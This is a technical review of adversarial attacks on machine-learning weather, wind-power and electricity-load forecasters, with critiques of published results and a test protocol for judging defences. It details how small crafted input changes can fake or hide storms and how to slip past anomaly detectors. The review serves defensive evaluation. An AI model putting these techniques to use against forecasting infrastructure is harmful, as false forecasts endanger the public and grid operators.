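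If the attacker raises two of the three readings by 0.6, the average rises by 0.4 and the median by 0.6, so the median is now the worse choice. With five sensors, the median would tolerate two false readings, provided that the attacker has to compromise each sensor separately. If an attacker has an independent 1% chance of controlling each of three sensors, the chance of controlling two or more is about 0.03%. If all three report through one data feed that has a 1% chance of being compromised, the chance is 1%.

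Readings from sensors in different places also differ for real reasons. When a thunderstorm passes over only one of three rain gauges, the median discards the storm. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026), which compares four algorithms for detecting rain gauges blocked by dust or debris, notes that many methods use well-maintained reference stations or weather radar. Radar can confirm that the storm was real, and an attacker who controls the gauge probably doesn't control the radar. Some of the stations in that work run on batteries and send data over mobile networks, so readings often go missing. When one of three sensors is missing, the median of the other two is their average, which removes most of the protection.

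### Quality control at weather agencies

Most global weather models start from a grid of values rather than directly from instrument readings. Agencies fill this grid by data assimilation, which combines new observations with a short forecast made from earlier data. If the short forecast for a grid point is 15 °C, a nearby station reports 17 °C and the agency trusts both equally, the grid value is 16 °C. With the same weighting, a reading that is 2 °C too high raises the grid value by 1 °C, and by less where other instruments cover the same area. The short forecast serves as an extra source, but it isn't independent if the attacker also altered the earlier data.

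Agencies also reject implausible observations. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) describes the usual rules, which check that an observation is consistent in space and time and reasonably close to the best estimate. These rules are meant to catch faults and natural noise, and small deliberate changes can pass them.

The thresholds can be wide. *FuXiWeather2* (2026), an AI system for estimating the state of the atmosphere, first rejects satellite brightness temperatures outside 50 to 350 K. It then compares each remaining observation with an average for its broad latitude zone, calculated so that outliers barely affect it. Brightness temperatures are rejected if they are more than 6 standard deviations from that average, and other observations if they are more than 4. If the standard deviation in a zone were 10 °C, a thermometer in a place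 where the true temperature equaled the zone's average could read 39 °C too high and still pass. Comparing observations with a short forecast instead would allow much tighter limits.

*Learning more physically realistic dynamics in machine-learning based weather forecasting* (2025) discards observations in its experiments if they differ too much from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. A live system has no finished reconstruction to compare with, and ERA5 is not a fully independent check because it draws on many of the same observations.

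Some newer AI models skip data assimilation and forecast straight from observations. *Machine learning is revolutionizing weather forecasting* (2026) points out that assimilation also provides quality control and bias correction, so developers who drop it lose a defence unless they replace those functions. The paper also predicts that machine learning will take over much of quality control and allow forecasters to use more commercial data and internet-connected sensors. More sources would reduce the influence of each, but would give attackers more places to insert false data.

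### False storms and hidden storms in GenCast

Imgrund and colleagues tested how much an attacker could do after this averaging, using GenCast, a weather model from Google, as the target. GenCast starts from random noise and removes it in about 40 steps, guided by the two latest weather maps, until it has a map for 12 hours later. It then uses its own output to forecast further ahead.

The attacker is assumed to have the model's parameters, which is realistic because developers have published those of many leading weather models. Computing a gradient through all 40 steps would take too much computation, so the attack replaces them with two, one at a high noise level and the other at a low level. It draws new levels in each of 50 iterations so that the perturbation doesn't depend on one particular draw of noise. After each iteration, the attack rescales the perturbation so that, for every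 weather variable, it averages zero over the globe and stays within the noise limit.

Imgrund and colleagues set that limit relative to the background error, the gap between a short forecast and the final assimilated state. About 100 satellites supply data to the system, so they reason that an average satellite accounts for over 1% of the observation error. They allow the attacker to increase the noise by at most 0.25% of the background error. In their abstract, they describe the attack as changing less than 0.1% of the measurements, but the limit applies to the size of the noise, and the attack may alter every point on the grid.

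The tests covered 100 populous places and random dates in 2022, with about 1,500 target combinations in all. Each attack tried to create a false extreme of wind, heat or rain in the forecast two days ahead, meaning a deviation beyond the 99th percentile. On average, this took a noise increase of about 0.08% for wind and temperature and less than 0.05% for rain. At the 0.25% limit, the attack raised predicted wind speed by 30.7 m/s, temperature by 24.6 °C and 12-hour rainfall by 221 mm. Places far from the equator needed somewhat more noise, but even the hardest places to attack were within the limit.

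In the three-sensor example, averaging cuts one source's effect to a third. In this attack, the researchers estimate that the attacker had less than a hundredth of the influence on the input, but the model amplified it enough to forecast a storm that wasn't there.

The attack could also hide real events. Imgrund and colleagues altered the data from two and a half days before the peak of three historical disasters:

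- For Cyclone Amphan in 2020, the forecast rain disappeared from the target region. The false forecast showed the storm raining itself out over the ocean, which looks plausible.
- For the European heat wave of 2006, the extreme heat vanished even outside the target region. The forecast fell to between 5 and 10 °C around the North Sea, which a meteorologist would probably question, though an attacker could choose a milder target.
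- For Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the predicted landfall moved away from New Orleans.

These are three chosen cases, so they show that hiding an event is possible but not how often it would work.

The evidence has two larger limits. First, Imgrund and colleagues altered the gridded state, not raw observations. A real attacker would have to find false satellite readings that produce the intended grid after assimilation, and data from other sources might blur the pattern the attack depends on. Second, agencies update forecasts at every time step, so the attacker would have to keep up the deception until somebody acted on the false forecast. Imgrund and colleagues argue that their noise limit is conservative enough to make the attack realistic, which is plausible, but only a test that includes assimilation could confirm it.

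### The variance test

Imgrund and colleagues gave the defender an ideal statistical test to see whether it could expose the attack. The test assumes that the natural noise in the grid is Gaussian, with a constant and exactly known variance, and raises an alarm if the total variance is too high. The table shows the share of attacks the test caught when each method used just enough noise to create a false extreme. AdvDM and DP-Attacker are earlier attacks on image and robot-control models.

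| Attack | Wind | Temperature | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | >99.99% | 99.92% | >99.99% |
| DP-Attacker | 95.04% | 45.85% | 95.33% |
| Imgrund and colleagues | 3.07% | 2.96% | 0.20% |

The paper's conclusion that statistical detection isn't viable goes further than its result supports. A test for excess variance always flags attacked data at least as often as clean data, so a detection rate of 0.20% means the false alarm rate was 0.20% or lower. Few agencies would need it that low. If an agency tests one state every 12 hours, a false alarm rate of 5% produces about three false alarms a month.

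A looser detection threshold might catch many more attacks. The variances of independent errors add, so a perturbation 4% as large as the background error raises the total noise by only 0.08%. The published detection rates roughly fit a test that pools about 5 million grid values and almost never raises a false alarm. If the test works that way, allowing 5% false alarms would catch about 80% of typical wind and temperature attacks and nearly half of rain attacks. This rough estimate still relies on ideal assumptions. Real errors are correlated at neighbouring grid points and their variance changes with the weather, so a working test would do much worse.

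The variance test also doesn't check the pattern of the changes, such as whether the wind still fits the pressure field, or compare one satellite's data with another's.

### Checking against physics and restricting the sources

Imgrund and colleagues first consider checking every AI forecast of extreme weather against a traditional model, which simulates the physics of the atmosphere. This would miss attacks that hide extreme weather, because a forecast of calm weather would never trigger the check. Disagreement between the two models also wouldn't prove an attack, since AI models sometimes predict real extremes earlier and more accurately than traditional models do.

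Comparing all of the AI model's forecasts with those of a physics-based model, not just the extreme ones, would close the first gap. This takes little extra computing while agencies still run physics-based models every day. Switching to the physics-based model whenever the two disagree would reduce accuracy on clean inputs if that model does worse on those forecasts. Asking a meteorologist to review the disagreement adds error only if the meteorologist wrongly overrides the AI model. Imgrund and colleagues reject running both models in parallel as a long-term solution, but it seems worthwhile as long as both kinds of model exist.

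Imgrund and colleagues don't discuss a weakness in checking an AI forecast against a physics-based one. Both models usually start from the same assimilated grid, so false data in the grid reaches both. A perturbation that exploits a quirk of the AI model will probably have little effect on the physics-based model, but one that exploits the atmosphere's real sensitivity to small changes may shift both forecasts together. Running a physics-based model on the altered grids would show which is more common, but they report no such test. Without one, their advice to delay large-scale use of AI weather models unless the data sources are fully trusted is hard to assess, because traditional models might be vulnerable too.

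Using only trusted sources would protect both models, but it could reduce accuracy. In the three-sensor example, relying on one trusted thermometer instead of the average of three raises squared error on clean data by 11%. How much accuracy a weather agency would lose depends on which sources it trusts. Satellites supply nearly 90% of assimilated data, and Imgrund and colleagues count 49 satellites run by United States agencies, 14 by European ones and 3 by Chinese ones. An American agency could exclude foreign satellites and still have many, but most countries have few or none of their own. An agency's own systems can also be compromised, as in 2014, when a cyberattack compromised four websites of the US weather agency NOAA and temporarily disrupted its satellite images.

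An agency could use all its data for the main forecast and make a second forecast from trusted sources as a check. It could also divide its sources into three separate groups, make a forecast from each, and take the median for each quantity. If an attacker controls sources in only one group, the median lies between the forecasts from the other two. However, each forecast uses only about a third of the data. None of the weather studies discussed here measures how much accuracy this loses on clean data, but the loss may be large where observations are already sparse.

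Imgrund and colleagues also consider adversarial training and expect it to take too much computation or harm performance, but they didn't try it. Their attack suggests why it would take so much. Each of its 50 iterations runs the denoising network eight times, twice for each of four forecast steps, so preparing one attacked example takes about 400 runs, compared with one run per example in ordinary training. Brief fine-tuning on 1% of the data would take about as much computation as four ordinary passes through all of it. That looks feasible for a large developer, though the effect on clean accuracy is unknown.

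Later work has repeated the warning more often than it has tested defences. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026), which uses GenCast to generate physically plausible perturbations, calls the vulnerability a serious security risk. As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a test of a global weather model with a defence against such attacks.

### Neighbouring data as a check

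Two attacks on FourCastNet, a weather model from NVIDIA, give some evidence on whether data from neighbouring places could expose or weaken an attack. *FABLE* (Deng, Galib and colleagues, 2025) describes one designed to keep the altered weather map looking natural. It splits the input into smooth and rapidly varying parts and puts most of the change into the rapidly varying part. On global temperature data, the goal was to move the forecast for a chosen place by 9 to 10 °C, and the inputs were changed by an average of about 0.2 °C.

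They then tested three standard anomaly detectors. Precision is the share of alarms that were real. The last column shows what the false alarm rate would be if half of the test inputs were attacked.

| Detector | Attacks caught | Precision | Implied false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | 7% | 66% | 4% |
| Isolation forest | 95% | 65% | 51% |
| Local outlier factor | 53% | 64% | 30% |

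Deng and colleagues take these results as a sign that detection needs more sophisticated methods such as the isolation forest, but that detector probably caught 95% of attacks mainly by flagging a great many inputs. Assuming half the inputs were attacked, all three detectors flagged attacked inputs a little under twice as often as clean ones, which is too weak a signal for an operator to act on.

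The attack may have a weakness that these detectors didn't exploit. When it changes only the rapidly varying part, it raises one value and lowers its neighbour by the same amount. Readings of 10 and 12 might become 10.5 and 11.5, which leaves the average at 11. A forecasting model given only averages over small blocks of grid cells and time steps would therefore hardly be affected by the attack. It would also lose real detail, and an attacker who expected the averaging could change the smooth part instead. Those changes would probably be easier to detect, because Deng and colleagues found that changes to the smooth part disturb the natural patterns more.

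In *Forecasting Fails*, Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025) attacked FourCastNet's temperature forecasts. In one test, they altered only the input temperatures over South America. The forecast there changed but didn't match the false forecast they were trying to produce. They suggest that the model mixes information across regions, which dilutes a local change. If so, unaltered data from surrounding regions give some protection without reducing accuracy on clean inputs. However, they tested only one region this way, and they hope to strengthen the attack.

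They also stress that FourCastNet withstands random noise but not their smaller, crafted perturbations. The comparison is misleading because it uses total size, even though the noise was added to all 20 variables and the perturbation to only one. The perturbation to temperature alone had 0.565 times the total size of the noise, but it changed each affected value by about 2.5 times as much. If both are in standardised units, the typical change is about 0.76 standard deviations, or about 16 °C for surface temperature. Checking the data against a few independent thermometers would immediately expose changes that large.

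An attacker can also tamper with the forecast after the model has produced it. In *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models*, Deng, Santos and colleagues (2025) altered forecasts from GraphCast, another Google model, to redirect the cyclone tracks that a separate program extracts from them. An agency could detect this tampering by running GraphCast again on a protected copy of the inputs and comparing the results, without losing accuracy on clean inputs. The rerun would not help if the inputs themselves were false, which is the harder attack the researchers also describe.

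## Testing a defence against targeted attacks

Developers usually report a defence's error under attack as one average over all the hours of the forecast, and that average can hide a successful targeted attack. Suppose a utility forecasts a steady 100 MW of demand for the next 24 hours, with a mean absolute error (MAE) of 3 MW, and starts a reserve plant if the forecast for any hour exceeds 110 MW. An attacker raises the forecast for 7 p.m. by 20%, to 120 MW. The day's mean forecast rises by only 0.8% and the MAE goes from 3.0 to at most 3.8 MW, but the utility pays to start a plant it doesn't need. An attack that made the forecast for every hour wrong by 6 MW would double the MAE without pushing any forecast past 110 MW.

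A test therefore has to name the harmful forecasts in advance and measure how often an attacker can produce them.

### Target shapes and a score for reaching them

Zhang and colleagues build false targets by changing the model's own forecast, on the reasoning that an attacker wants a subtle, systematic error that is hard to spot. If $\hat x_\tau$ is the original forecast for step $\tau$, the target is

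$$y^*_\tau = a\,\hat x_\tau + c(\tau),$$

where $a$ stretches or reverses the forecast and $c(\tau)$ shifts it by an amount that can depend on the step. The table applies their four shapes to a forecast of 10, 12, 14 and 12.

| Shape | Setting | False target |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | $a=1.5$, no shift | 15, 18, 21, 18 |
| Flipping | $a=-1$, no shift | −10, −12, −14, −12 |
| Drift | $a=1$, shift grows by 1 per step | 11, 14, 17, 16 |
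| Local offset | $a=1$, shift of 3 at the third step only | 10, 12, 17, 12 |

This form of flipping makes no sense for electricity demand, which can't be negative. A tester could instead flip the forecast around its mean, which gives 14, 12, 10 and 12 and turns the peak into a trough. The false 7 p.m. peak is a local offset.

To measure success, Zhang and colleagues use the relative error deviation, the share of the starting distance to the target that the attack removes:

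$$\frac{\text{distance before}-\text{distance after}}{\text{distance before}}.$$

If the forecast starts at a distance of 10 from the target and ends at 4, the score is 0.6. A score of 1 means the forecast matches the target, and a negative score means it moved further away. For untargeted attacks, the score is the rise in forecast error divided by the clean error.

PGD attacks cut the distance between TimesFM's forecast and the attacker's target by 58% to 80% when the target changed the whole forecast, but by only 27% to 47% when the target was a local offset covering a quarter or half of the horizon. Zhang and colleagues conclude that local targets are harder to reach, probably because the models smooth over neighbouring steps.

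That may be true, but the score exaggerates it. Suppose the target raises six of 24 hours by 10 each, for a starting distance of 60. The attack gets those six hours exactly right but also moves each of the other 18 by 5. That leaves a distance of 90 and a score of −0.5, even though an operator who only cares about those six hours would call the attack a complete success. If the target had raised all 24 hours by 10, the same remaining distance would have scored 0.63.

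A small clean error also inflates the untargeted score, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. PGD raised TimesFM's error to roughly 60% of the average value on US births and 1,400% on BizITObs-L2C, a set of measurements from computer services. Yet the score was twice as high on births, at 30 against 15, because the clean error there was about 2%, compared with 91% on the computer data.

Some of the targeted scores are far below zero. For local offsets covering a quarter of the horizon, PGD averaged about −6 against UniTS, so the forecast ended about seven times as far from the target as it started. Scores this low are better evidence that the attack went wrong than that UniTS resisted it. An attacker who changed nothing would score 0, and one who kept the best perturbation found so far could not score below 0 when measured by the distance being minimised.

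Zhang and colleagues scale the budget by the variance of the window, which causes a separate problem because variance changes with the square of the units. Suppose a load series has a standard deviation of 100 kW and $\varepsilon$ is 0.5. In kilowatts, the variance is 10,000, so the attacker may move each reading by 5,000 kW, or 50 standard deviations. In megawatts, the variance is 0.01, so the attacker may move each reading by 0.005 MW, or a twentieth of a standard deviation. Zhang and colleagues perturb raw inputs, so the same $\varepsilon$ can allow a trivial attack on one dataset and an unrealistically large one on another. Multiplying $\varepsilon$ by the standard deviation instead would fix this.

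### A test on wind power forecasts

*Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts* (Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues, 2023; published in a journal in 2024) reports one of the few tests of a defence against attacks designed to produce a false forecast of the attacker's choosing. The two kinds of network attacked are now dated, but the design of the test is still useful.

The first model is a recurrent network that forecasts the output of a single wind farm for the next eight hours. It reads the farm's output over the past 12 hours and a wind speed forecast for each of the next eight. Heinrich and colleagues trained one for each of ten Australian farms. The second model forecasts wind power for the whole of Germany. It is a convolutional network, a type designed for images, and for each hour it forecasts, it reads five hourly maps of forecast wind speed, each with 100 × 85 grid cells.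 Heinrich and colleagues trained eight of these networks on different parts of the data.

The attacker may change only the wind speeds, each by up to 0.15 standard deviations, or about 0.5 m/s. Heinrich and colleagues chose this limit from the power curve of a common turbine, on which such a change should never alter output by more than 10% of capacity. This is a good way to set the limit because it shows how far an accurate forecast could legitimately move.

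One study used PGD with 100 steps to push the eight-hour forecast towards a rising, falling, constant or zigzag curve. The zigzag has no obvious use to an attacker, but it tests how freely an attacker can control the forecast's shape. The study also ran "semi-targeted" attacks, which make the forecast as wrong as possible while keeping it inside a band, such as 50% to 75% of capacity. An attacker might prefer these because a forecast inside a plausible band attracts less attention.

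Three scores between 0 and 1 summarise the results, with 1 the most robust. The performance robustness score (PRS) compares the attacked forecast with the truth, and the deformation robustness score (DRS) compares it with the attacker's target:

$$\mathrm{PRS}=\min\!\big(e^{\,1-E_{\text{attacked}}/E_{\text{clean}}},\,1\big),\qquad \mathrm{DRS}=\min\!\big(e^{\,1-D_{\text{before}}/D_{\text{after}}},\,1\big).$$

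$E$ is the forecast's RMSE against the truth and $D$ is its RMSE against the target. The total adversarial robustness score (TARS) is the harmonic mean of PRS and DRS, so it is low if either is low. If an attack raises $E$ from 5 to 7.5 and cuts $D$ from 10 to 4, PRS is $e^{-0.5}$ = 0.61, DRS is $e^{-1.5}$ = 0.22 and TARS is 0.33.

To defend each network, Heinrich and colleagues trained it only on windows altered by untargeted PGD, then tested it against all the attacks. Errors in the table are percentages of installed capacity. The TARS columns show the range over the four curves and the four bands.

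| Model and training | Clean RMSE | RMSE, untargeted PGD | TARS, curves | TARS, bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind farms, ordinary | 12.90 | 15.30 | 0.86–0.90 | 0.78–0.84 |
| Wind farms, adversarial | 13.24 | 14.99 | 0.90–0.93 | 0.82–0.88 |
| Germany, ordinary | 5.24 | 46.18 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.01–0.10 |
| Germany, adversarial | 6.22 | 7.77 | 0.69–0.79 | 0.46–0.67 |

Training on untargeted attacks also protected the German model against targeted ones, including the zigzag. This is the most useful result because, if it holds elsewhere, developers don't have to guess which false forecast an attacker will want. The evidence is limited, though. The training and test attacks used the same algorithm and budget, with no random starts, and the defended model was weakest when the attacker only had to keep the forecast between 25% and 50% of capacity. Heinrich and colleagues also note that the targeted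 attacks still succeeded on individual windows, which matters if attackers can choose when to attack.

The paper describes the loss of clean accuracy as slight for both models. It was 2.6% for the wind farm model but 19% for the German model, which few operators would consider slight. By the break-even formula, the German defence still lowers average error if attackers tamper with more than about 2.5% of forecasts, because the undefended model was so vulnerable to attack. The wind farm defence lowers average error only if they tamper with more than half. Training used only attacked windows, so mixing in clean ones might have preserved more of the accuracy.

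A defence can raise its PRS by making clean forecasts worse, because PRS divides the attacked error by the model's own clean error. With the average errors in the table, the defended German model scores about 0.78. If its clean error had stayed at 5.24 and its attacked error had still been 7.77, it would have been more accurate on clean inputs and equally accurate under attack, but its score would have fallen to 0.62. Dividing by the undefended model's clean error would remove this incentive.

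The wind farm models resisted attack mainly because the attacker could change so few inputs. Each forecast used eight wind speeds, compared with 42,500 for each hour of the German forecast, where many tiny changes can add up to a large effect. In one example, the attacker had to change the wind speeds by 3 standard deviations, or about 10 m/s, to bring a wind farm's forecast close to the target. With changes that large, the false wind speeds had much the same shape as the false power forecast. The model was correctly forecasting the output that such winds would produce, and no defence could prevent this without making the forecast unresponsive to wind.

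Random noise hardly affected either model. Trying 100 random perturbations per window left the German model's RMSE at 5.22%, while PGD with the same limit raised it to 46.18%. The model would have passed a test that used only noise, even though an attacker could change its forecasts almost at will.

### Making the attack strong enough

A defence that withstands one attack may still fail against another, so testers need to try hard to break their own defence. Several published results show how easily a weak attack can make a defence look stronger than it is.

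For their attack without access to the forecaster, Anand and Pappas assume that multiplying every reading by some number multiplies the forecast by about the same number. The attacker then only has to find the largest number that keeps the error below the alarm threshold. If the next 12 true values have a Euclidean length of 1,000 and the threshold is an error of length 400, the attacker can multiply the readings by nearly 1.4. The calculation uses the true future values, which a live attacker would have to replace with a forecast.

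On the electricity dataset, the simple attack beat PGD by at least 33% when PGD used a step length of 0.00001. At that length, even 10,000 steps could move the window by no more than 0.1. With a more sensible step length, PGD did about as well as the simple attack. The results on the other datasets are more worrying for testers.

| Dataset | MAE, PGD | MAE, multiplying the readings |
|---|---|---|
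| San Francisco traffic | 0.0692 | 0.2607 |
| River flow | 8.89 | 12.43 |
| US births | 379.5 | 922.4 |

On births, the undefended model's clean MAE was 379.1. Testing with PGD alone would have suggested that the model was almost immune, but multiplying the readings raised the error to 2.4 times the clean level. This attack takes almost no compute and amounts to a targeted attack whose goal is a scaled forecast, so it belongs in every test.

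Zhang and colleagues fix the PGD step at 0.05 for all datasets and take 300 steps. If the step is in the same units as the readings, no reading can move by more than 15 units, however large the budget. On a series that barely varies, a step of 0.05 can exceed the budget, so the perturbation jumps from one edge of the allowed range to the other. A tester can avoid both problems by setting the step as a fraction of the budget and trying several fractions. Heinrich and colleagues set the step as a fraction of the budget, and chose the number of steps so that doubling it did not make the attack more successful. They left out random starts because these made little difference in early trials, but a defence can change that, so it is safer to restart the attack from several random points and keep the best result.

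Gradients can also be misleading, as they were for TimeMoE under untargeted attack and even more clearly under targeted attack. When the goal was to halve the forecast, PGD left TimeMoE's forecast slightly further from the target than it started (a score of −0.13), while random search removed 60% of the distance. The search used by Zhang and colleagues, SimBA, picks a pattern of changes at random, adds a little of it to the input, and keeps the change if the forecast moves closer to the target. Otherwise it tries subtracting the pattern. Because SimBA doesn't use gradients, it can find weaknesses that PGD misses when gradients are misleading. Wavelets, which are short bumps of various widths, worked better as patterns than changes to single readings or smooth waves.

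If a black-box attack runs out of queries, however, its failure is weak evidence that the defence works. ZOO, the weakest method in the comparison, estimates the gradient by changing one reading at a time. With a window of 128 readings and a limit of 500 queries, it can estimate the full gradient at most about four times, while PGD computes it 300 times.

Some defences use random noise or random subsets of the readings, so the forecaster's gradient changes from run to run and the attacker has to average over many runs. Suppose the true average effect of raising a reading is 0.2 and individual runs scatter around it with a standard deviation of 1. The gradient then has the wrong sign about 42% of the time if it comes from one run, and about 2% of the time if it is averaged over 100. A test that computes only one gradient per step will therefore overstate the protection from randomness, which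 mostly just slows the attack. After the attack, the tester should measure its success with fresh noise, because a perturbation can be tuned to the noise used to build it.

For a defence with several parts, the tester has to attack all of them together. If $s$ is the detector's suspicion score and $T$ its alarm threshold, the attacker can minimise

$$\mathcal{L}\big(f_d(x+\delta),\,y^*\big)+\lambda\max\!\big(0,\,s(x+\delta)-T\big),$$

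where $f_d$ includes any cleaning step as well as the forecaster. The second term is zero while the detector stays quiet and grows once it would raise an alarm, so the attack can search along the edge of what the detector tolerates. Heinrich and colleagues use a similar penalty to keep forecasts inside a band. Anand and Pappas simply stop at the alarm threshold instead of looking for a way around the detector, so the errors they report are probably lower than a determined attacker could cause.

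Rounding and similar steps have a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so PGD would never change the input. The usual solution is to apply the rounding when computing the forecast but ignore it when computing the gradient. Zhang and colleagues did not run gradient attacks on Chronos or TabPFN-TS, which sort values into bins before processing them. The modest results of black-box search against Chronos may therefore understate its vulnerability.

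Running the attack at many budgets helps test whether the attack itself works properly. Every perturbation allowed under a small budget is also allowed under a larger one, so the best possible attack can't get weaker as the budget grows. Zhang and colleagues found that targeted attacks stopped improving beyond a certain budget and sometimes got worse, which they attribute to oversteering. Such a decline means the search is missing perturbations it had already found at smaller budgets. At a very large budget, the attack should also be able to cause large changes in the forecasts of any model that uses its inputs. If it can't, the tester should check the attack for faults before crediting the defence.

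The same curve also gives the operator a more practical number, the smallest budget at which an attacker can produce a harmful forecast.

### Attacks that could happen

A test can also be too hard if it gives the attacker powers that nobody would have. The most common is changing a reading after the forecaster has used it.

Suppose an attacker wants to raise one forecast from the two-lag forecaster by 0.2, which requires the latest reading to be 0.087 too high and the previous one 0.087 too low. On a live meter, the attacker has to lower the previous reading an hour earlier, which also lowers the forecast issued then by 0.14. If the attacker stops after the false rise, the next forecast is 0.06 too low because the raised reading is now the previous one. The operator sees a dip, a jump and another dip, which is much more suspicious than a single false forecast. Testing each window separately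 would miss this pattern.

Su and colleagues measured how much damage an attacker can do with a single false value per reading. They attacked four forecasters on three datasets, changing each reading by up to 10%. The table gives the average rise in MSE when the attacker knows the model, and when the attacker builds the perturbation on one model and uses it on the other three.

| Dataset | PGD, known model | Su and colleagues, known model | Su and colleagues, other models |
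|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 4.6% | 10.9% | 6.5% |
| Electricity | 5.4% | 25.7% | 8.0% |
| Traffic | 1.9% | 9.5% | 2.1% |

The comparison favours their method. PGD computes a different perturbation for each window, so the same reading can get conflicting values. They picked one of these values at random for each reading, which breaks up changes that were computed to work together. A fairer comparison would use an attack that fixes each false reading when it first arrives and then plans the next one around it. Some of the rival attacks improved the forecasts. One lowered SegRNN's squared error on traffic by 3.8%, which suggests a weak attack more than a robust model.

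A limit of 10% of each reading also depends on where the scale places zero. The attacker may change a thermometer reading of 1 °C by up to 0.1 °C and a reading of 30 °C by up to 3 °C, although the thermometer is no easier to tamper with at 30 °C.

These attacks are untargeted and rely on later readings. A realistic targeted test would process the data in order. At each hour, the attacker sees the readings so far, changes only the newest one, and tries to bring the current and upcoming forecasts close to the target. The attacker can use a forecaster to guess future readings. This test takes longer to run because each choice depends on the earlier ones, but it measures what someone with access to a meter could do.

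Attackers also don't need to attack at every time step. If a live attack like INTARG multiplies the error by 2.42 at a tenth of time steps, and the clean error is the same at every step, the average error over the whole period rises by only about 14%. Reporting the error on the worst 1% or 5% of forecasts alongside the average would reveal these large errors.

Comparisons of forecasters with different windows should also fix the number of readings the attacker controls. Zhang and colleagues found that lengthening the window from 128 to 512 readings increased the error under PGD more than sevenfold. But the attacker could change half of the readings in each window, 64 in the short one and 256 in the long one. Someone who tampers with a feed for two days controls 48 hourly readings whatever the window's length, so this result probably overstates the danger of long windows.

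Matching the target hour by hour may not be enough for an attacker. A false forecast that is close to the target on average but jagged would look odd next to the usual daily cycle. If operators inspect forecasts by eye, a tester could also compare the false forecast with the target using the cycle-based distance in *Fre-CW*.

Forecasters built on language models need to be tested with black-box attacks, because they often read numbers as text and the attacker may be able to reach them only through a paid service. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) proposes an attack that works only by querying the model. If the service limits how many queries a customer can make, the test should use the same limit.

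### A test protocol

The following procedure combines these points. It assumes an operator who already has an undefended forecaster and is considering a defence for it.

1. List the forecasts that would cause harm, such as an evening peak at least 10% too high, together with a few general shapes like scaling and drift. Set the tolerated margin for clean cost at the same time, both overall and for peak hours.
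2. State which readings the attacker can change, how many, and by how much in physical units or standard deviations. Each reading gets one false value, chosen without knowledge of the future.
3. Tune the defended and undefended forecasters equally well and run both on the same clean windows. Record the average error, the error in extreme hours, the coverage of the stated intervals and the false alarm rate.
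4. Attack each forecaster separately, including its detector and any cleaning step. Use PGD with several step sizes and restarts, a black-box search, the attack that multiplies all readings, and perturbations built on the undefended model. Count the defence as broken on a window if any of these produces the harmful forecast without an alarm.
5. Repeat this over a range of budgets, up to one so large that the attack ought to succeed.
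6. Trigger alarms on purpose and measure the error of whatever forecast the defence then uses.

A test on a small number of windows can't rule out that an attack sometimes succeeds. If an attack fails on all of 50 independent windows, its true success rate could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 windows with no successes, and overlapping windows don't count as independent.

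The table shows possible results for an hourly load forecaster with a detector and a fallback. All the numbers are invented. The attacker tries to make the forecast evening peak at least 10% too high and may change the latest 12 readings by up to 0.25 standard deviations. The defence may reduce accuracy on clean inputs by up to 1% overall and 2% in peak hours. The test uses 200 attacked windows.

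| Illustrative measurement | Undefended | Defended |
|---|---|---|
| Clean MAE, all hours | 1.000 | 1.006 (95% interval for the rise: 0.3% to 0.9%) |
| Clean MAE, highest 5% of hours | 2.00 | 2.09 |
| Clean MAE, lowest 5% of hours | 1.60 | 1.61 |
| Outcomes inside the "80%" interval | 80% | 79% |
| False alarms, share of clean windows | – | 1.5% |
| Harmful forecast, one PGD run that ignores the detector | 62% | 4% |
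| Harmful forecast, best of all attacks on the whole defence | 71% | 38% |
| Median budget needed, in standard deviations | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| MAE in peak hours if the attacker forces an alarm | 2.00 | 3.10 |

Against attackers who know about the detector, the defence cuts successful attacks from 71% to 38%, give or take about seven percentage points. A developer who reported only the first and sixth rows could claim a cut from 62% to 4%, with error on clean inputs rising by only 0.6%. The overall rise in clean error is within the margin, but error in peak hours rises by 4.5%, more than twice the tolerated amount, and those hours account for three quarters of the total rise. An attacker can also easily spoil peak forecasts by forcing an alarm. This operator should probably reject the defence as it stands and look for a better fallback, which would reduce both the added error in peak hours and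 the damage from forced alarms.
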